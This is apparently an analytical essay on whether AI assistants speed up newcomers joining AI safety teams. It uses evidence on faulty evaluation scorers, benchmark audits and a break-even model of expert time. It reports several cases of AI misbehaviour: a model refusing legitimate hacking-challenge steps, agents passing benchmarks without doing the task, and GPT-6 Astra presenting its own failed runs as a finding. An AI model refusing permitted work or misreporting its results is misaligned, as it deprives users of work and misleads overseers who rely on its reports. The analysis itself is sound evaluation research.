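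Interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight require more theory. They let researchers read and change a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, so a newcomer has to know roughly what those numbers represent. Small mistakes can also be hard to notice. For example, TransformerLens normally adds a marker to the start of a prompt. A newcomer who counts words from the original sentence may study the wrong position, and the code will still produce a neat graph. An assistant could probably explain this problem, because the library's public tutorials include a warning about it.

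Code inside an AI company is harder to reach because an outsider needs a contract, security approval and permission to use particular models. METR's public instructions for Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, illustrate this on a small scale. A developer has to build software images and log in before running a simple test, and even the local version assigns its models to an access group.

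Most models were also not trained on private code, so assistants start with less information about it. An agent can still search the files if the company allows it, and many of Anthropic's staff use Claude every day to understand existing code. Google's engineers also worked faster with AI on internal code, although Google may have trained its tools on that code. So assistants can help newcomers with private code, but they are less likely to account for its quirks than for those of TransformerLens.

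### Research code and product code

Most of the studies of programmers used product code, which many people rely on and which usually has extensive tests. Researchers often write code for a single experiment, change it daily and test it lightly. Some safety code has stricter requirements. For example, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors for tests and for a new version number when a change could affect results. The existing evidence should apply fairly well to such frameworks, and less well to the scripts that researchers build on top of them.

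Experiments can also be expensive to repeat. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes running 40 hacking challenges ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, or up to a billion in total. A web developer can rerun a test in seconds, but a newcomer who makes a mistake in a run like this may not find out until the next day, after spending a lot of money.

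Inspect Evals advises contributors to begin with a cheap model and a few examples. Such a trial catches crashes but often misses rarer problems. If a fault affects 2% of examples, a trial of ten examples will miss it about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

The worst errors in AI safety code produce a believable but wrong number. Product code has silent errors too. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 defects from open-source projects, 129 of which gave a wrong result instead of an error message. Developers fixed half of the 212 within 88 days, often after users had complained. An experiment may have no users, and people who don't know what its result should be won't report that it is wrong.

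Such errors seem to be common in safety evaluations. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The agent reported major flaws in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of nine fields, compared with 14.1% of coding tasks. About half of the problems in the safety tasks concerned scoring.

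People checked 56 of the major flaws the agent reported, drawn from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate also held for the safety tasks, about 31% of those tasks would have a major flaw, not counting any the agent missed.

### A scorer that rewards refusals

Suppose a question in a computer security evaluation describes a machine that runs SSH, FTP and a web server, and asks which an attacker would probably exploit first. The correct answer is "FTP". The evaluation uses a scorer built into Inspect that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, looks for the target text anywhere in the model's output. The model refuses to answer, saying it can't help anyone attack a machine running SSH, FTP and a web server. The scorer marks this refusal correct because it contains "FTP".

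In this invented example, model A answers every question and gets 120 right. Model B refuses 80 questions and gets 72 of the other 120 right, but 60 of its refusals happen to repeat the target text.

| How the evaluation treats refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches text, as written | 120/200 = 60% | 132/200 = 66% |
| Counts them as failures | 120/200 = 60% | 72/200 = 36% |
| Leaves them out | 120/200 = 60% | 72/120 = 60% |

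The faulty scorer makes the more cautious model look better at hacking. Nothing about a score of 66% would make a newcomer suspicious.

Real benchmarks have had similar faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents and includes some requests that an agent should turn down. An agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat one that used GPT-4o. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter, stopped without writing the required summary, and received a perfect score.

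Refusals can also lower scores. Dubois and colleagues read some of a model's logs because it was doing unexpectedly badly on the hacking challenges. In several cases the model had refused to take important steps, often describing them as too dangerous. Model B's 66% would probably not be surprising enough to prompt the same check.

### What an assistant would and would not catch

An assistant would easily catch a misspelt function name or a scorer that crashes. It could also write tests for the scorer, but a test with one right answer and one wrong answer would pass even if the scorer mishandled refusals, so somebody has to think of testing a refusal.

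Agents are not yet good at thinking of such cases unprompted. Patel and colleagues gave 11 models tasks based on real changes that had introduced a defect. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks but also avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When told what the defect was, they fixed it 91.2% of the time. Asking them in general terms to anticipate problems helped some models but often made them worse at the original task.

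These figures do not show that people would do better, since every task came from a change whose human author and reviewers had all missed the defect. A newcomer who asks an assistant "does this scorer handle refusals correctly?" will probably get a good answer, but may never learn that there was a problem if they ask only for a working scorer.

A general request to look for bugs is less reliable than a specific question. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search 20 projects for bugs. Agents that audited a whole project at once found under 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Agents given a few files at a time found many more, but even the best found only 20.8%. Most of the agents' other findings were real bugs, though often of a different kind. Agents tended to report faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed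 to handle some kind of input. A scorer that overlooks refusals also fails in this second way.

Good instructions can supply the specific question. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review*, a set of instructions for agents, tells them to consider whether a model could get a perfect score without doing the task. It also warns that matching text is usually a poor way to identify refusals. An agent that followed these instructions would probably flag the faulty scorer.

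Agents with detailed instructions have found faults that experts missed. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and software environment. The models found 12 defects in a scientific benchmark that had been through several rounds of expert review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Checking 50 tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15. But such audits miss some problems. Wang and colleagues' agent clearly found only 14 of the 21 problems that maintainers had independently identified in another benchmark.

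Assistants can also search the logs after a run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses language models to look for cheating because it has too many logs for people to read. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but some refusals contained none of them, so they had a language model classify whole logs instead.

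Even this kind of search depends on knowing what to look for. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, which describes the project's workflows for agents, includes a default check for attempts that failed because the agent refused. Model B's refusals count as successes, so that check might miss them. A newcomer could add a check for refusals among the successes, but only after realising that refusals might be counted that way.

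The easiest check is to read a few answers the scorer marked correct. Of model B's 132 "correct" answers, 60 are refusals, so a random sample of five has about a 95% chance of including at least one refusal. An outsider could do this on the first day without understanding the code.

Repairing the scorer takes more judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* treats a detected refusal as no answer and scores it zero, which would give model B 36%. That is a reasonable measure of what the model does when asked. To estimate what a criminal could do after removing the model's safeguards, 60% may be closer, although the refused questions could be harder than the rest. An assistant can explain both options, but choosing between them requires someone who knows what the evaluation is for.

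Grading the answers with a second model instead of the text match would introduce another source of error. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests checking a grading model against 50 to 100 trusted labels, such as human ratings. Inspect leaves an answer out of the average when the grading model gives no usable grade, but counts refusals as zeros. A newcomer who looks only at the final percentage could easily miss this difference.

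### The evidence for each stage

**Access and set-up.** Agents can fix installation problems, but the evidence that this saves newcomers much time is weak and consists largely of participants' comments in the study by Borg and colleagues. Agents can save little time on a public project that installs in a few commands. At a company, most of the delay may be waiting for account approval, which no assistant can give.

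People at Microsoft and Anthropic reported that assistants saved them time getting oriented, but participants in small experiments on unfamiliar code showed no better understanding of it. There is moderate evidence that newcomers with assistants get started sooner, and weak evidence that they understand the system sooner.

The evidence is best for a newcomer's first changes, mainly because of the 21% gain in Google's trial, and current agents can do far more than the tools Google tested. Google's result should apply well to a bug fix in Inspect but applies less well to an experiment script, because a change to the script can pass every test and still make the experiment's result wrong.

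**Experimental judgement.** By this stage the newcomer has to choose a useful experiment, notice a suspicious result and decide whether to trust it. The closest evidence is indirect. BCG's consultants and the participants in METR's fine-tuning pilot gained from better tools, but the researchers had chosen their problems for them. Nobody has shown that assistants help outsiders acquire research judgement faster, and the experiments on learning suggest that handing too much work to them could delay that learning.

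### An illustrative estimate

Suppose an outsider who can already program needs 12 weeks to become useful on a safety codebase: two for access and set-up, three for orientation, three for first changes and four for experimental judgement. These numbers are assumptions. The total is somewhat longer than the two months Beko reports for new developers because the outsider also has to learn a new field.

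| Assumption | Access and set-up | Orientation | First changes | Judgement | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| First changes take 21% less time | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 11.4 |
| Orientation and first changes take half the time | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, but judgement takes 50% longer | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Orientation and first changes take no time | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
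| Everything takes half the time except one week of waiting for approval | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

Halving the middle two stages would save three of the twelve weeks. Even an assistant that made both stages instant would leave six weeks. To get below that, it would have to shorten the wait for access or help the newcomer develop judgement sooner.

The 11.4-week case is closest to what a trial has measured, but it probably understates how much current agents can help with first changes. Nine weeks seems plausible, though it assumes that orientation time is halved, and the evidence for that is mostly self-reported. If newcomers learn so little from AI-written changes that they take 50% longer to develop judgement, most of the saving disappears.

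The time needed for access could matter more than any of this. If a company takes six weeks to approve an outsider instead of two, the total without AI rises to 16 weeks, and halving the middle stages only cuts that to 13. By contrast, an experienced machine-learning researcher might need only one week to learn a project's standards. That person would need nine weeks without AI and six with the middle stages halved, a saving of a third.

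The table also lists the stages as separate, but people develop some of their judgement while making their first changes. If an agent makes all those changes, the newcomer may still have to develop that judgement later, which is another reason to doubt the six-week figure.

### What training programmes and researchers say

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and mentors people entering the field. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that anyone trying to enter a field without language models was "making a mistake", but that people shouldn't use them blindly for everything. Nanda thought their usefulness had changed a lot over the previous 6 to 12 months, and had begun using them heavily only a few months earlier.

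Nanda's guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), recommends spending no more than a month on the basics before starting research projects of one to five days each. Short projects seem a sensible way to use assistants, since newcomers discover their mistakes quickly. The guide deserves some weight as an experienced mentor's opinion, but it doesn't compare similar learners with and without AI.

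The maintainers of Inspect Evals recommend coding agents too. They believe agents currently work best in "centaur" mode, in which a person and an AI combine their strengths. A person must review and test AI-written code before submitting it, and contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. The rule about replies mainly spares maintainers from talking to a machine. It may also reveal whether a newcomer understands the change, although a contributor could ask an assistant for the explanation and reword it.

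ARENA teaches the technical skills needed for AI safety work. ARENA says its summer 2026 course lasted five weeks, starting with an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), evaluations and final projects. The 29 participants in the previous course rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average. ARENA judges its courses by whether they attract good people, teach them the skills, connect them with other researchers and speed up their move into the field. None of these criteria separates the effect of the teaching from the effect of an AI assistant.

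A course like this would be a good place for a trial. ARENA could randomly assign some participants to attempt each exercise before consulting an assistant, then test everyone on finding faults in an unfamiliar evaluation. With 29 people split into two groups, only a very large difference would be likely to show up, so ARENA would need to combine results from several courses.

### Preparing before a crisis

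A serious AI incident could suddenly create work for many more safety researchers than a team has. Arranging access in advance would be the most reliable way to save time. If a company had already approved a group of outsiders and checked that their accounts and software worked, the nine-week case would take seven weeks. The company would need to repeat the checks from time to time, since permissions expire and software changes.

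Teams can also write down more of what their members know. Agents working on Inspect Evals are instructed to consult a file on the project's conventions, common mistakes and known weaknesses before they change anything. Another agent workflow compiles this file from past pull requests, issues and review comments. Newcomers can read it too, and it may contain some of the undocumented knowledge that agents lacked in earlier studies. But it can include only what somebody already wrote down, so veterans would still need to add the reasons for important decisions.

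Agents working on Inspect Evals also list what they are unsure about, which gives a newcomer a place to start checking. The project's *Evaluation Checklist* separates checks that an agent can make using only the code from those that a person should make. Code tours would suit parts of the codebase that rarely change, such as the path a model's answer takes from the sandbox to the scorer.

Practice tasks with known answers could help newcomers develop judgement, the stage where the evidence for assistants is weakest. Tu and colleagues found defects that would make good exercises. In one task, the instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution used another. In another, the instructions required drugs to be written in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the scorer checked for their ordinary names. A newcomer could look for the fault, with or without an assistant, and then compare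 their answer with the confirmed one.

An assistant may have seen published faults in training or may find them online, so teams should also plant some new ones in their own code. They could also save logs from old experiments, including some that misled people at the time, so that newcomers can practise reading results without paying for new runs. Veterans would have to prepare all this, but they could do it while they still had time to spare.

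Inspect Evals also recommends writing a "gold solver", a simple program that submits known correct answers to confirm that the scorer accepts them. A team could pair it with a program that repeats each question and refuses to answer. If the refusing program scored above zero, a newcomer would know the scorer was faulty before paying to test a model.

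## Whether assisted newcomers add to what experts with agents can do

A veteran who teaches a newcomer could spend the same hours directing agents. Faster onboarding therefore helps a safety team only if the newcomer adds more than those hours would have produced. As agents improve, the veteran's time becomes more valuable, so newcomers have to add more to justify the teaching.

### The break-even condition

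Let one expert hour be the work that an experienced member of the team does in an hour without AI. Let v be the newcomer's weekly output in expert hours, including what they produce with agents and minus the cost of their mistakes. Let r be the hours a week that experts spend supervising them, by teaching, answering questions and reviewing changes. Let g be the output of one expert hour spent on agents. The newcomer adds to what the team can do if

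v > r × g

With r = 8, a newcomer must produce more than 8 expert hours of work a week if g = 1, and more than 24 if g = 3.

Eight hours of supervision a week may be more than ordinary onboarding takes. Beko's senior developers reported spending 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, which is only one or two hours a week over two months. With g = 3, such a newcomer would need to produce at most about 7 expert hours of work a week to make up for that time. But Beko's hires joined a product team, and checking an outsider's experiments could easily take longer.

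A rising g also weakens the case for newcomers less than the formula suggests, because they have agents too. Suppose that without agents, a newcomer produces as much in a week as an expert does in 12 hours, and needs 8 hours of an expert's supervision. If agents triple everyone's output, the newcomer produces the equivalent of 36 hours and the expert gives up 24 to supervise, so the team gains. If agents triple the expert's output but raise the newcomer's by only half, the newcomer produces 18 and the team loses. In this example, the team breaks even when agents multiply the newcomer's output by two-thirds as much as they multiply the expert's. Novices met that threshold with code completion in most trials, but there is very little evidence on agents.

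The condition also applies to a single week, and most newcomers will not meet it at first. Suppose g = 3 and a newcomer spends nine weeks producing 10 expert hours of work a week with 8 hours of supervision. The team loses 14 expert hours a week, or 126 in total. If the newcomer then produces 30 a week with 2 hours of supervision, the team gains 24 a week and recovers its loss in just over five weeks. With g = 10 and the same newcomer, the team loses 630 expert hours and needs another 63 weeks to recover them. In a two-month emergency, the team would do better without this newcomer in both cases, unless it had done the onboarding beforehand.

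### How much an expert can do with agents

The most detailed recent evidence on g comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work at the company, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

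The main published measure is an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the index rose 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the full case is.

If AI has doubled the rate of progress mainly by speeding up researchers, g must be greater than 2, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the researchers' speedup from the two ways models improve, which are larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two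 matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of their product, so researchers' output must rise by the square of two to three, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10, because researchers who work faster use up the easiest improvements sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

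Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress in methods is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is researchers' output and C is computing power for experiments. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast, L must be 5.3 times as high if C has only followed its earlier trend, 3 times as high if C is double its trend, and 2.5 times as high if C has grown in step with L. The same doubling in overall progress is therefore compatible with very different values of g.

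Before the assessment appeared, METR researcher Thomas Kwa made a lower estimate than Cotra's, guessing in a July note (2026) that overall research would be twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagreed with the note. Kwa also warned against using the amount of code as a measure, since AI might speed people up more than twentyfold on code that is only 5 to 20% as valuable as their normal work.

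| Basis for the estimate | g | Expert hours of work a newcomer must exceed each week if r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from agents | 1 | 8 |
| Median answers on value in METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | 11 to 16 |
| METR, July 2026, for a company whose research is twice as fast | 3.5 | 28 |
| Cotra, for Anthropic in late 2026 | About 10 | 80 |

Most safety teams probably have a lower g than Anthropic, whose staff use unreleased models and have far more computing power. But g can rise quickly. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If a team with g = 2 on Opus 4.6 got the same speedup from Fable 5, its g would rise to 3.6. A newcomer who needed 8 hours of supervision would then have to produce 29 expert hours of work a week instead of 16.

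METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research much further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it found no obvious ones for the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. One possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck but that it could still appear later. If it did, a team would gain less from extra people and from extra expert hours with agents.

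### The case against newcomers

Kwa also ran a two-hour tabletop exercise at METR in early 2026, in which a manager and two researchers pretended to have much stronger agents. The imagined agents succeeded on half of the checkable tasks that would take a person 200 hours, and on 80% of those that would take 40 hours. Real agents at the time succeeded on half of the tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The players kept their real jobs and priorities, and recorded hour by hour what they and their agents would do over two simulated days.

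Most players guessed that they had done three to five times as much as they would have with the real agents. Kwa writes that the agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them, so feedback and prioritisation became the bottleneck. On the second day, Nate Rush was fully occupied just understanding what the other players' agents had built. Tom Cunningham, another player, felt like the head of a research laboratory who spends all day commenting on other people's work. He wrote "Only the senior survive," and expected people with less experience in the field to struggle to contribute.

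Kwa also sketched how a future METR project on sabotage by groups of AI agents might go. In the sketch, the project takes 42 days but needs only about 8 hours of work by agents, apart from running the evaluations. Reviews of the findings by METR's leadership and an AI company take 22 of those days. Waiting for access to an unreleased model and fine-tuning public ones takes another 10. Contractors spend 6 of those 10 days checking a sample of completed tasks. A newcomer could help with the checking, but the project would not finish sooner even if the checking took no time.

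This is weak evidence, because three people were imagining tools that did not exist. None of them was a newcomer, and Kwa warned that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done. One rule of the game also favoured Cunningham's conclusion by removing a possible advantage of junior staff. Under that rule, agents with the relevant context could write as well as an entry-level METR employee.

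Slow feedback may even reduce how much an expert gives up by teaching a newcomer. The g in the condition is the value of the next hour an expert spends on agents, which can be much lower than the value of an average hour. An expert who has started every useful task and is waiting for a company's comments loses little by spending an hour with a newcomer. Kwa expects people to fill such gaps with other projects, but only until switching between them becomes too inefficient.

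Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. That fits Brooks's law, but most safety teams are only deciding whether to add a few newcomers to a group that already has agents. Adding a few newcomers takes much less coordination than hiring many people.

### Work that agents still get wrong

Agents still need people to check and correct them, even on fairly ordinary office work. In late 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human employees on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in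 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard either.

One of the mistakes resembles those that make safety evaluations misleading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even a newcomer to the field would probably have noticed the missing answers after opening a few of the runs.

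The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that took judgement. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they usually start with clearly defined tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, and a newcomer who mainly made such charts would soon add very little.

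Checking agents' work could be more lasting. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours a week on it, and a newcomer who makes the first checks reduces that to 12 but needs 4 hours of supervision. The expert gains 4 hours a week, which are worth 4 × g. If s is the number of expert hours the newcomer saves, then v = s × g, and the break-even condition becomes

s > r

Because g cancels out, a newcomer who saves experts more time than they take up is worth having no matter how good the agents are, as long as the experts have useful work for their agents to do.

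Epoch's test doesn't show that newcomers can save that much time. They might miss important errors or report many false ones, and the expert would then have to check everything again. Newcomers would also have to find errors that a second AI misses. Language models can already audit benchmark tasks cheaply, a first check that a team might otherwise have given to a newcomer. Kwa expects agents to supply more evidence that their own work is correct, such as tests and notes on where they implemented each line of a design. That would let experts check faster too, leaving less time for a newcomer to save.

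### Newcomers who know something the team doesn't

A skilled newcomer may be able to do work that the team's experts, even with agents, could do only slowly. Suppose a safety team of programmers wants to test whether models give dangerous help with biology. An agent can write the questions and the scoring code, but the programmers may be unable to tell whether the answers are right. They are not biologists and, like BCG's consultants, might trust the AI too much.

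If the programmers would need 60 hours to learn enough to check the answers, and a biologist can check them in 10, the biologist's v for that week is 60. With 8 hours of supervision, the team gains as long as g is below 60/8, or 7.5. The 60 hours count only if the team needs the check. Otherwise the check is a Cadillac task and could be worth far less.

An experienced machine-learning researcher from another team is also a newcomer, but probably needs less supervision and can already choose experiments and recognise suspicious results. Epoch's tests suggest that agents are still weak at this kind of judgement. The agents could propose promising research directions, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

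### Which newcomers pass the test

Rearranging the condition gives v/r as the highest g can go before a newcomer stops being worth the supervision. All the figures in the table are invented, and v stays fixed as g rises in every row except the last.

| Newcomer and work | v | r | Adds to the team if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider planning their own experiments in the first month | 6 | 8 | g is below 0.75 |
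| Programmer making well-specified changes with an agent | 20 | 8 | g is below 2.5 |
| Biologist checking answers that the team can't judge | 60 | 8 | g is below 7.5 |
| Experienced machine-learning researcher running experiments | 45 | 5 | g is below 9 |
| Newcomer whose first checks save experts 8 hours a week | 8 × g | 4 | g has any value above zero |

If g is between 1 and 2, as respondents to METR's survey suggested, most newcomers who can already program should be worth having after their first few weeks. An outsider who still needs close supervision to plan experiments would not be worth having, although the team might accept the loss if that person was likely to stay.

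When g reaches about 3, making well-specified changes no longer justifies 8 hours of supervision a week unless agents also raise the newcomer's output. If supervision took 4 hours, the programmer in the table would justify it up to g = 5. Reducing supervision time (r) is therefore as useful as raising the newcomer's output (v). Arranging access early, writing down conventions and preparing practice tasks should all help reduce it.

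If g is near 10, the newcomers most likely to pass are those who save experts' time, bring rare and necessary knowledge, or gain nearly as much from agents as the experts do. A team working as fast as Cotra believes Anthropic's researchers do should probably not start teaching general programmers during a crisis.

A team should estimate g from its own work, because the published figures vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests collecting data from employees and correcting for low-value tasks they would not have done without AI. A safety team could do this for a few weeks while its experts also record the hours they spend on each newcomer and the hours each newcomer saves them.
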